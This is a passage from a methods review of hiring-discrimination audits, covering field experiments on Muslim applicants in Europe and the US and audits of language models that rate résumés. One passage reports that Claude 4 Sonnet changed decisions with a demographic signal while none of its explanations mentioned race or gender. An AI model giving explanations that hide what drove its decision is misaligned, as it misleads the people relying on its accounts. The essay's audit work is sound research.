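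The origin gap mixes the effects of origin and religion. An employer who rejects a Moroccan applicant with secular volunteer work may dislike Moroccans, or may assume the applicant is Muslim and dislike Muslims. If many employers already make that assumption, they learn little from the word "Muslim", and the disclosure gap understates the effect of religion. The signal was also mild, since helping at a Muslim community center is weak evidence of how devout a person is. For both reasons, 3.7 points is probably a low estimate of the total effect of religion.

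Di Stasio and colleagues also checked whether employers simply disliked any mention of religion. For nine origin countries with both Christian and Muslim populations, such as Lebanon and Nigeria, some applications listed a Christian community center. Callbacks fell significantly when applications mentioned the Muslim center, but not when they mentioned the Christian one. This agrees with Valfort's finding that the particular religion matters and not just its disclosure, although mentioning the Christian center did not raise callbacks.

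The data are consistent with the same disclosure gap in all five countries. The gap is statistically significant by itself only in Norway, and the researchers describe the religious penalty as more severe there than in Spain. However, the adjusted estimates are −6.0 points in Norway (standard error 3.0) and −3.2 in Spain (standard error 2.3), and the 2.8-point difference is smaller than its own standard error of nearly 4. There is better evidence that the origin gap varies, since it was significantly smaller in Spain than elsewhere.

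Valfort makes a similar mistake with French regions. She says the Muslim penalty grew with support for the National Front, a far-right party, because the penalty was statistically significant where the party was strongest. But the interaction between the penalty and the party's vote share was only about a fifth of its standard error. Finding a significant gap in one group but not in another does not show that the gaps differ. Auditors who compare several language models or religions will risk the same mistake.

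### Headscarves and inferred race

In the five-country experiment, disclosing the Muslim center lowered callback rates by 3.1 points for men and 3.6 points for women, with no sign of the extra male penalty that Valfort found in France. The gap by origin was larger for men. Men with roots in sub-Saharan Africa had a callback rate 9.8 points lower than men with roots in Eastern Europe, while the gap for women was 3.6 points and not statistically significant.

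Neither experiment tested the headscarf, but *Discrimination unveiled* (Fernández-Reino et al., 2022) compared veiled and unveiled Muslim women in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. This comparison holds gender and religious affiliation constant, so it measures the effect of visible religious practice. In Germany and the Netherlands, the study found discrimination against veiled women only in jobs with a lot of customer contact. The penalty in Spain was much smaller.

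According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, almost 70% of unveiled applicants for customer-facing jobs in the Netherlands got a positive response, compared with 35% of veiled applicants. In Germany the figures were 53% and about 25%. These gaps are several times larger than the one for volunteering at a Muslim community center. A headscarf is harder to overlook than a line about volunteering, and employers can also infer from it that customers will see the applicant's religion.

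Morocco World News (2022) reported that unveiled Muslim women in Germany and the Netherlands did as well as non-Muslim women from the majority. If that is right, employers in those jobs penalized the headscarf rather than Muslim affiliation as such. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since Di Stasio and colleagues found that across their five countries, minority women with secular volunteer work had a positive response rate 8.3 percentage points lower than majority women did.

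The signal a headscarf sends may depend on how it is tied. In an earlier headscarf experiment in Germany, the economist Doris Weichselbaumer used photographs of one woman who could plausibly have been either German or Turkish, so that the face stayed the same when the name or scarf changed. IZA, the labor-economics institute that published the study as a discussion paper, noted that discrimination would probably be greater against women who tied the scarf in a more traditional way.

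*Cumulative disadvantage?* (Yemane, 2020) tested whether religious and racial discrimination combine in US hiring. Between June 2016 and June 2017, Yemane sent 2,107 applications, one per employer, to jobs advertised on CareerBuilder in 49 states. The applicants had 35 different ethnic backgrounds. Half volunteered for a religious association and half for a neutral one. The applications did not state race, and Yemane assumed employers would infer it from the applicant's name and country of origin.

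The callback rate for applicants with a Muslim association was 9 points lower than for those with a neutral one. A Christian association made almost no difference, and the 3-point penalty for a Buddhist or Hindu one could be due to chance. Among ten backgrounds for which both religions were plausible, such as Albanian, Egyptian and Filipino, the callback rate was 11 points lower for Muslims than for Christians. Because the origins were the same, that gap is good evidence that employers reacted to religion. The results also suggest that the penalty the Connecticut researchers found for disclosing almost any religion does not hold for American employers in general.

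The callback rate was 7 points lower for applicants whom employers would probably see as non-white than for those they would see as white. The Muslim penalty was larger for the apparently white applicants than for the others, which corresponds to a positive b₃. Applicants who were both non-white and Muslim did worst, but not significantly worse than applicants who were only one or the other. Yemane suggests that one sign of difference is enough for some employers to discriminate against an applicant.

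That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. Comparing non-white Muslims with white Muslims tests whether b₁ + b₃ is zero, while overlapping penalties require b₃ itself to be positive. With about 2,100 applications spread over several races and religions, a moderate extra penalty could also go undetected.

### Church and mosque volunteers in Belgium

The missing fourth cell is a majority applicant with a Muslim affiliation. Devos and colleagues included such applicants, alongside comparable minority applicants, in an experiment in Belgium, but they asked recruiters for ratings instead of sending applications to employers. Between April and June 2026, 177 professional recruiters each rated four invented candidates for a job in their own organization, giving 708 ratings in all. The recruiters said on a scale from 0 to 10 whether they would advise inviting the candidate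 to the next round.

Each profile combined three signals that varied independently:

- The name was Belgian or foreign. Foreign names were Polish on Christian profiles and Turkish on Muslim ones.
- The photograph either had no religious sign or showed a cross pendant, a headscarf or, for Muslim men, a beard.
- The candidate volunteered at a local community organization or at a Catholic church or mosque.

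The researchers generated the faces with AI and chose ones that other raters had found ethnically ambiguous, so that only the name would signal origin.

Religious volunteering was the only signal with a statistically significant effect, lowering the rating by 0.68 points compared with secular volunteering. The religious sign in the photograph lowered the rating by 0.27 points and the foreign name by 0.32. The weak result for photographs may be partly due to the beard, since many non-Muslim men have one.

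The researchers found no significant difference between the penalties for church and mosque volunteering, but their sample is too small to support their conclusion that the two were equal. Only about 80 of the 708 profiles listed a mosque and about 160 a church. Judging from those numbers, the standard error of the difference between the two penalties would be around half a point, so a difference of nearly a full point could have gone undetected. The profiles also included no Turkish Christians, so comparing Christians and Muslims with foreign names also means comparing Poles and Turks.

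The penalty for religious volunteering depends somewhat on the method of analysis. Devos and colleagues checked in two ways whether recruiters were hiding their prejudices. When they excluded the recruiters who scored highest on a test of the tendency to give socially approved answers, the penalty grew to 0.85 points. When they gave more weight to recruiters with higher truthfulness scores, it fell to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. The penalty also remained significant under only two of three corrections for testing several signals at once.

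The recruiters' other answers hint at the reason for the penalty. They rated candidates they took to be Christian or Muslim as more honest and conscientious than candidates whose religion they could not tell. But they expected colleagues to be less willing to work with someone who volunteered at a church or mosque. The penalty barely changed when the researchers accounted for how religious a candidate seemed, so this did not explain it. They suggest that recruiters saw religious volunteers as belonging to a community outside the mainstream.

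### Why the Belgian and French results differ

In both countries, signs of religious commitment seem to have hurt Muslim applicants, although Valfort's estimate for that effect alone was not significant. The results for Christians differed between the countries. French employers called back religious Christians more often than non-religious ones, but Belgian recruiters gave church volunteers lower ratings.

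The most obvious difference is that Valfort measured real callbacks, while the Belgian study measured hypothetical ratings. Valfort's employers believed the applicants were real, and calling them back took time. The Belgian recruiters knew they were in a study, had nothing at stake and saw four profiles together, which may have helped them guess the topic. If they wanted to appear fair, they had more reason to hide a dislike of Muslims than of churchgoers, which could make unequal penalties look equal.

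The Belgian recruiters did not rate candidates with foreign names significantly lower, yet Valfort lists Belgium among the countries where field experiments have found strong discrimination against applicants with North African or Middle Eastern names. This difference may be partly because at least half of the foreign names were Polish. Still, if the ratings missed discrimination by origin, they could also have missed some discrimination against Muslims.

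Social pressure does not explain why church volunteering lowered the ratings, but the choice of activity used to signal religion might. Valfort chose Scouting because recruiters value it and because a Scout leader is unlikely to seem like a fundamentalist. Leading Catholic Scouts may suggest responsibility and a conventional upbringing, whereas volunteering at a church points more directly to worship. The two activities may differ in more than how religious they make an applicant seem, and an employer could like one and dislike the other.

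The Christian applicants also differed between the two experiments. Valfort's were all Lebanese immigrants, for whom a Catholic affiliation may have suggested that they fitted into French society. Most of the candidates in the Belgian experiment had Belgian names and did not need to signal that they fitted in. On this explanation, the effect of religion depends on the applicant's origin. Devos and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two, but with their sample they could easily have missed one.

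The French and Belgian experiments also differ in timing, occupations and hiring stage. Valfort applied for accounting jobs in 2013 and 2014, before the 2015 terrorist attacks in France, while the Belgian recruiters judged candidates for eight occupations in 2026. The Belgian profiles also said that a colleague had already preselected the candidates, so the recruiters were deciding at a later stage than employers reading a new application.

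Di Stasio and colleagues and Yemane both found a penalty for Muslim volunteering and none for Christian volunteering, which is closer to Valfort's result than to the survey's. On whether employers treat Christian and Muslim affiliations alike, three field experiments with real employers probably deserve more weight than one survey of 177 recruiters. The survey is more useful for what field experiments cannot measure, such as which religion recruiters infer and how they expect colleagues to react.

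An audit of a language model could directly test the explanation based on the signal. The auditor would give each résumé a Catholic, Muslim or secular Scouting role in one set of requests, and church, mosque or secular volunteering in another, with majority and minority names in both. If the model favored Catholic Scouts but marked down church volunteers, the choice of activity would account for at least part of the result. An audit that used only one of the two activities would then give a misleading picture of how the model treats Christians.

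## From employers to models: the Texas teacher applications and the fourteen-model replication

The European experiments changed a few lines on invented résumés. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) started with real job applications and gave them to language models. Their study is the clearest example of applying the method to models instead of employers, but it and the main replications since cover only race and gender, not religion.

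Through a public records request, the researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had both sent a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions, and they transcribed the answers. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic.

### Eight versions of each teacher

Changing the name on a real application is not enough, because many other details can reveal the applicant's identity, such as a mention of a husband or attendance at a historically Black college. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, colleges, titles such as "Mrs.", third-person pronouns, references to being a wife or a father, and explicit mentions of ethnic background or appearance. They replaced each college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed the locations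 of jobs held during college because these might have contradicted the new college.

They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders, for a total of 6,408. To choose the names, they trained a statistical model on 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records to predict race and gender from a person's first and last name. They used the twenty names in each group that the model classified with the highest confidence.

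The main outcome was the overall hiring rating, from 1 to 5. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, the newest of them from early 2024, so the estimates are now history. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps. The chart of results from Gaebler and colleagues runs only from −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. For GPT-3.5, 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. (That conversion is rough, because the shares they report for the ratings add up to 110%.)

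They reran the experiment on GPT-3.5 with several changes. They had GPT-4 translate the prompt into another language and back to get new wordings, dropped the interview transcripts, and added an instruction to follow federal guidelines on discrimination. They also replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to students. The pattern persisted each time, but they did not repeat these checks on the other seven models.

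Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other jobs or applicants, and that a correspondence audit can miss much discrimination. A screening system that deleted every name before scoring would pass a name-swap audit, yet it could still infer identity from the rest of the application. When they deleted names, pronouns and similar details from the real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

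Religious details pose the same problem. Gaebler and colleagues do not list religious activities among the details they removed, so a teacher's church youth group would presumably have appeared in all eight versions and not affected the gap.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues used invented applicants, but many more of them. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, using distinctively Black and White names from the American field experiments. Each of 14 models gave a yes-or-no answer for every candidate.

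The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. Gao and colleagues call this larger than the human gap, using a within-employer estimate of 1.6 points for human employers. The model's gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues reported for human employers overall.

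Nine of the 13 later models significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The other four models showed no clear gap. The table shows eight of the models. Positive gaps favor White or male candidates, and asterisks mark gaps that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Callback rate in race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
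|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.4* | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.2* | −0.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.2* | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.1* | +0.1* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.6 | −0.7 |

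Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, but only one model represents the earlier generation. They also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggest that a common training process produced both gaps. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.3 for the 13 models with both results, and about zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same method of building profiles. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference, so that model's results deserve less weight.

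Other audits of GPT-3.5 also suggest that a pro-White gap is not a fixed property of the model. Gaebler and colleagues found that a later version favored women and minority applicants. The next experiment found another pattern.

### Race and gender together

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each résumé work experience, education, skills and a name that suggested race and gender. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

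The interaction effect is large. Adding the separate effects of being a woman and being Black gives 0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08, but Black women scored +0.38, so the interaction is +0.46 points. Averaged over men and women, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below White ones. An audit that reported race alone would have found almost no difference, even though the model scored Black men lower than White men and Black women higher than White women.

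These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but some applicants will be close to any cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

The team extended the study to five models for its 2025 version in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that all five favored women and that most scored Black men below White men. That conflicts with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose 2024 models mostly favored Black names. The two teams used different résumés, prompts and outcomes, and nobody has run both designs on the same models to see which difference matters.

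### What happens when the prompt names a company

Most audits use a bare prompt, but an employer would probably describe the company and say how selective it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details matter. They started with real IT résumés and prompts that told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company name, job locations and text from the company's careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

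With these additions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described a job at Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

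Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than from the company details themselves. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to show a gap. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% as its gap grew. To separate the two causes, an auditor would have to add the company description while holding the acceptance rate constant.

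Karvonen and Marks also tested a signal much like a religious affiliation. They removed other identity cues from the résumés and added membership in a college's "Alumni Tech Network." Some models favored members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over members from Georgetown and Emory. The models' written explanations did not reveal this sort of bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

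### Explanations for the reversal

The pattern has persisted in newer models. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants using prompts that explicitly stated their race, gender and education. For a management job, all 18 rated Black applicants higher than White ones, by an average of 1.1 points out of 100, and 17 rated women higher than men. On average, the models also rated Black applicants and women higher for a loan and an apartment. Chupilkin does not settle what causes the gaps.

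A common explanation is post-training, in which developers train a model on selected examples and human feedback after it has learned to predict ordinary text. Gaebler and colleagues suggested in the 2025 version of their study that efforts to correct bias at this stage had gone too far, and Gao and colleagues favor a similar account. The best evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which compared ten models before and after post-training. For jobs in 177 occupations, the models chose between two candidates whose qualifications differed and whose race, gender and disability status were stated. Post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold.

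That figure probably exaggerates the change in preference. Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications. Post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates therefore grew by roughly 10% to 50%. Much of post-training's effect may have been to make the models' choices less random, which would enlarge any preference they already had.

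The pre-trained models already leaned slightly toward women and Black candidates, which also fits poorly with the idea that models learn a pro-White bias from ordinary text and post-training then reverses it. The pre-trained models tested did not include GPT-3.5's, which may have behaved differently.

There are other possible explanations:

- **The employer's apparent values.** A model might favor minority candidates because it infers that the employer wants diversity. Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's careers page and the gaps stayed about the same size. The West Virginia test also counts against this explanation.
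- **Inferences from the same credentials.** A model might treat a good record as more impressive if the applicant probably faced obstacles. Wang and colleagues found that models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same skills, but penalized them more when the résumé listed no work experience. The gap could therefore change with the strength of the résumés, which might help explain why audits disagree.
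- **Recognizing the test.** Articles about hiring discrimination are probably in the models' training data, along with the well-known names that Gao and colleagues used. A model might then respond to the audit, not the applicant. The college experiment is some evidence against this, because the signal was one ordinary line on a real résumé.

Post-training is the best-supported cause of the gaps in current models. The evidence that the gaps reversed direction over time is weaker, because it depends heavily on one version of GPT-3.5 and one prompt.

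### Repeated applications, scores and prompts

An auditor can have a model score the same application repeatedly and average the scores to reduce chance variation. Averaging ten scores reduces the random error by a factor of about three (the square root of ten).

Chupilkin collected 17,280 ratings, but the hiring ratings all concern one job and one set of qualifications. Submitting that application another thousand times would make the estimate more precise without showing whether it holds for a nurse or an accountant. It also wouldn't remove the effects of particular names. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked the names to avoid signaling different races. An auditor therefore needs many résumés and many names per group, and should base the sample size on those rather than on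 the number of requests.

Many model audits measure scores instead of callbacks, so an auditor should report both the average gap in scores and the gap in selection rates at several plausible cutoffs. Among the real applicants in the Texas data, for example, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White applicants, but gave White applicants a rating of 4 or higher more often.

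The prompt is also part of the treatment, because a model, unlike an employer, gets many of its standards from whoever writes the instructions. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one that studied 361,000 résumés, showed this in older models. The researchers asked models to write an email telling an applicant the result, without specifying what it was. When the prompt gave no qualifications, women generally received more acceptances than men. When it described the applicant as "somewhat qualified," White names tended to do best. A finding therefore applies to a model and a prompt together, and an auditor hired to check a particular system should use the employer's own prompt.

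### Unequal variance at a hiring threshold

Having scores also helps address an objection to correspondence audits. In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that equal résumés do not guarantee a fair comparison if employers are more uncertain about one group than another.

Suppose an employer invites every applicant whose quality it judges to be above 80. The written qualifications are identical, but the employer also guesses at things the résumé leaves out. On average it guesses the same for both groups, but the guesses vary more for group A (a standard deviation of 10) than for group B (5). With normally distributed guesses, the invitation rates are:

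| Quality of the written résumé | Group A invited | Group B invited |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 85 | 69% | 84% |

An audit with the weaker résumés would find a large gap against B, and one with the stronger résumés would find an equally large gap against A. Yet the employer holds both groups to the same standard and thinks equally well of them on average. When the résumé falls short of the threshold, only an unusually favorable guess can rescue the applicant, and those are more common in the group with the wider spread. When the résumé is above the threshold, the wider spread produces more rejections. (A rejected applicant may reasonably reply that treating groups differently because of uncertainty is still discrimination. The objection concerns what the gap measures, not whether such treatment is fair.)

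David Neumark, another economist, published a correction in 2012. It requires résumés of varying quality. Let x be the quality of the résumé, and let g be 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The chance of an invitation is:

P(invite) = Φ[(βx + γg − c) / σ_g]

Here β is the value the employer places on written quality, γ is the employer's average bias for or against group 1, c is the threshold and σ_g is the spread of the guesses for each group. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. An auditor who tests only one quality level cannot separate γ from a difference in spread. Testing two or more levels shows how quickly each group's chances rise with quality. In the example, a 10-point improvement moves group A from 0.5 standard deviations below the threshold to 0.5 above it, and group B from 1 below to 1 above. The shift is twice as large for group B, so its spread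 must be half as large. Both groups reach a 50% chance at 80, so γ is zero. Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and still found discrimination against applicants with Black names.

The correction assumes that β is the same for both groups, meaning that the employer gives both the same credit for a better résumé. That assumption looks doubtful for language models, because Wang and colleagues found that models gave some groups more credit for the same skills.

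Scores remove much of the problem because the auditor can compare their averages directly, and a difference in spread does not bias that comparison. The auditor can also measure each group's spread instead of inferring it. But a limited scale can bring the problem back. In Chupilkin's hiring test, the average score was nearly 95 and one rating in seven was exactly 100, so the models had little room to rate a favored applicant higher. Even if average scores are equal, unequal spreads can still produce unequal selection rates once an employer applies a cutoff.

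When a model answers only yes or no, the objection applies to it almost as it does to employers. Callback rates in Gao and colleagues' race test ranged from 13% to 91%, so a gap in percentage points does not mean the same thing for every model. Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.0 points is larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.1. But on the log-odds scale, which accounts for how close a rate is to 0% or 100%, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about twice as large (0.26 compared with 0.12). An auditor could also ask the model for a score, or vary résumé quality enough to apply Neumark's method.

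### Changing the test to religion

None of these results shows how a model would treat Muslim, Jewish or Christian applicants. Post-training does not help every group that employers have disadvantaged. Wang and colleagues found that it increased the penalty for disabled candidates, who were on average 6% less likely to be chosen than similar candidates without a disability. They suggest this is partly because training data include less material advocating equality for disabled people. The effect of post-training on religious bias could resemble its effect on bias by race or by disability, or it could vary between religions.

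To test for religious discrimination with the Texas design, an auditor would first have to remove religious traces from the applications, such as a parochial school, a mission trip, a job at a synagogue or a remark about faith in an interview. Otherwise, one version of an application could describe someone who volunteers at a mosque and also leads a Bible study. Because these deletions change the application, they should be the same in every version.

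The auditor would then add an affiliation and vary the name's origin separately. Four affiliations (Christian, Muslim, a matched secular activity and an invented religion), two origins and two genders make 16 versions of each application, twice as many as Gaebler and colleagues used. Adding Jewish or Hindu applicants, or separating affiliation from religiosity, would require more versions.

The check on the signal would also need to cover religion, origin and apparent devotion instead of race and gender. If a model labels the mosque volunteer as both Muslim and foreign-born despite a majority name, the affiliation has not isolated religion from origin.

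Karvonen and Marks compared an open model's internal activations for different racial groups to find a direction associated with race, then held the activations at a neutral point along that direction. This greatly reduced the gap between the Black and White colleges, which suggests that the model was reacting to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. An auditor with access to an open model could look for a similar direction for Islam. If neutralizing it removed a penalty for volunteering at a mosque but left the effects of other volunteer work unchanged, that would be evidence that the model had inferred the applicant's religion and acted on it.

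## Stating religion or leaving it to be inferred: two 2026 audits that include Muslims

The best-known early work on religion and language models studied the text that models wrote rather than how they judged applicants. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) asked GPT-3 to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six of the continuations contained violent words such as "shooting" or "bomb", compared with about 15% for Christians. When completing an analogy, GPT-3 paired "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Counting keywords may have overstated how often the characters in the prompt committed the violence. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that in a hand check of a later GPT-3, those characters were not the perpetrators in 27% of the violent continuations.

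Two audits from June 2026 included Muslims and asked models for decisions. One, MIRAGE, covers hiring and lending, but its first version contains no real results. The other used everyday moral dilemmas and compared stating a person's identity with hiding it in a logic puzzle.

### The MIRAGE hiring and lending prompts

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a set of 1,200 prompts that swap five identities: Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular. Some ask for a story or a short biography. Others ask the model to screen job applicants, assess loans, summarize refugee claims or moderate posts.

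In the hiring prompt, the model has to rate a candidate's suitability from 1 (strongly unsuitable) to 5 (strongly suitable) and explain the score in one sentence. Only the candidate's name changes between versions. The job, a mid-level project manager in the technology sector, requires three to seven years of experience and a record of leading teams across departments. A formal project-management certificate is preferred. The candidate has five years of experience and led a team of eight that delivered a product on time, but has only an in-house certificate.

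Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately made the candidate borderline, so that either a 3 or a 4 would be defensible. This was sensible, because a model has little room to show bias when the right answer is obvious.

The lending prompt gives the model three rules:

- Approve applicants with a credit score of at least 700, debt payments of at most 36% of income and at least two years of stable employment.
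- Send the application for review if one criterion is marginal or missing.
- Decline if two or more criteria are clearly unmet.

The applicant has a credit score of 688, a debt ratio of 39% and two and a half years in the current job, with an earlier 18-month gap. The rules do not cover applicants with two marginal criteria, so the model has to choose between review and decline. A model that follows the rules would approve nobody with these figures, so this case cannot reveal a gap in approvals.

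Both prompts signal religion only through a name, so even real data could not separate religion from origin.

### Why MIRAGE's numbers are not findings

The numerical results in the MIRAGE paper can't serve as evidence, because Mohammad and Sheikh describe them as placeholders, both among the paper's limitations and in the main results table, where the entries are labeled "illustrative placeholders". The paper reports that every model treated Muslims worse in every task, with a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points in hiring and 7 to 18 in lending. Several of the references are also placeholders, including one whose authors are "TBD".

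The figures also contradict each other:

| Quantity | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in violent completions when models reason step by step | 12–34% (abstract) | 47–75% (calculated from the main table) |
| Gap between Muslim and non-Muslim cases | 9–22 points (abstract) | 7–27 points (results by task) |
| Violent completions by Llama-3.3-70B | 24% (main table) | 18.7% (appendix) |

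The list of six models includes Mistral Large in the main table, but parts of the appendix replace it with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main table also has no column for hiring.

The paper's comparison between stories and decisions also changes how religion is indicated. Some of the story prompts state it ("A Muslim man walks into a convenience store"), while the hiring and lending prompts only imply it with a name. The paper reports a weak correlation, 0.34, between a model's bias in the two kinds of task and concludes that the biases reflect partly independent failures, but the weak correlation could come from the difference in either the task or the cue.

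### How absolute differences create a gap

MIRAGE's measure of bias would be misleading even with real data. It averages the absolute differences between the scores for the Muslim and non-Muslim versions of each case, ignoring which version scored higher, so it counts every chance difference as bias. Mohammad and Sheikh promise a signed version but give no signed figures.

Suppose that an unbiased model gives the project manager a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, whatever the name. If the five-point scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, one point on it becomes 25 points. Scoring each version once has four equally likely outcomes:

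| Muslim version | Non-Muslim version | Signed difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −25 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | +25 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **12.5** |

The signed paired gap is correctly zero. The absolute measure reports a gap of 12.5 points from a model with no bias at all.

MIRAGE submits each prompt five times, which reduces the false gap if the auditor averages each set of five scores before comparing the averages. The number of 4s then differs between the two sets by 1.23 on average, which produces a false gap of about 6 points (1.23 ÷ 5 × 25).

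Testing more résumés does not solve the problem. The signed gap would approach zero, but the absolute gap would settle at about 6 points, and its narrowing confidence interval would make the false result look more certain. Repeating each prompt more often does reduce the false gap, but getting it down to 1 point would take about 200 repetitions of each version.

One of the placeholder tables illustrates this. Hiding the field that reveals identity cuts the average gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. But identity appears only once in each case file, so with that field hidden the two versions would be identical and the true gap would be zero. A remaining gap of 7.3 points in a real experiment would almost certainly be noise.

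There is a good reason to want something like an absolute difference, since opposite effects on different résumés cancel out in a signed gap. An auditor can detect such effects without counting noise as bias by scoring every résumé in two independent batches. Let D₁ be a résumé's signed gap in the first batch and D₂ its signed gap in the second:

Average squared gap = (1/*n*) × Σ (D₁ × D₂)

The chance errors in the two batches are unrelated, so they cancel on average. If religion has no effect on any résumé, the expected result is zero. If it has an effect, both batches tend to show it in the same direction, so the products are positive on average. This figure does not show which group the model favored, so the auditor should report the signed gap alongside it.

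### Earlier comparisons of stated and inferred religion

Developers often train models to avoid prejudice about named groups. If that training mostly teaches a model to be careful around words such as "Muslim", an audit that states the applicant's religion could miss a bias that appears when the model has to infer the religion.

*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) provided the first evidence for this, using story prompts to test InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained using human ratings. When the prompt stated the religion, the model wrote few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias against Muslims. Using full names common among each religion's followers raised the rate of violence several-fold and made the bias clearer.

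ChatGPT, the successor to InstructGPT, produced violent continuations at a similar rate when prompts used names, but it was much more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt stated the religion. Stating the religion seems to have suppressed the bias in InstructGPT but not in ChatGPT, so an auditor cannot assume that either type of cue will always reveal more bias.

Names may not be the best test of inference. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a set of questions for measuring stereotypes, includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer when the prompt stated that a person was Muslim or when a name suggested it, but gave a stereotyped answer when a cultural attribute implied it. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model may treat a well-known Muslim name much like the word "Muslim". Details such as languages and volunteer work could then produce different results from names.

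*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo on loan applications, indicating the applicant's religion either by stating it or through a name. With religion stated, the model favored Muslim applicants over Jewish ones by 0.057 and over Buddhist ones by 0.042. If these are differences in approval rates, they amount to 5.7 and 4.2 percentage points. The model's explanations mentioned religion in only about 3% of these cases. The average effect was similar for stated religion (0.049) and names (0.043), but those averages cover just five effects that the researchers had detected, too few to show that the two cues are equivalent.

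The direction is more informative. Abid and colleagues found that an earlier model from the same company associated Muslims with terrorism, yet GPT-3.5-turbo favored Muslims for loans in these comparisons. This doesn't show that a single model did both, but it is a good reason not to predict a model's lending or hiring decisions from the violent stories it writes.

### Hiding identity in a logic puzzle

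The second audit from June 2026 compared stated and inferred identity on a larger scale. Researchers gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a teacher has seen a fellow teacher, who is a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it.

Each prompt introduced four people, who differed in gender and in what the researchers called race. In the stated condition, the prompt listed each person's identity. In the hidden condition, the model had to infer the identities from clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian". The prompt then told the model to assume that one of the four was the person in the dilemma, such as the bullying teacher, and asked what to do. The researchers counted how often the decision moved toward or away from the option that was better for that person.

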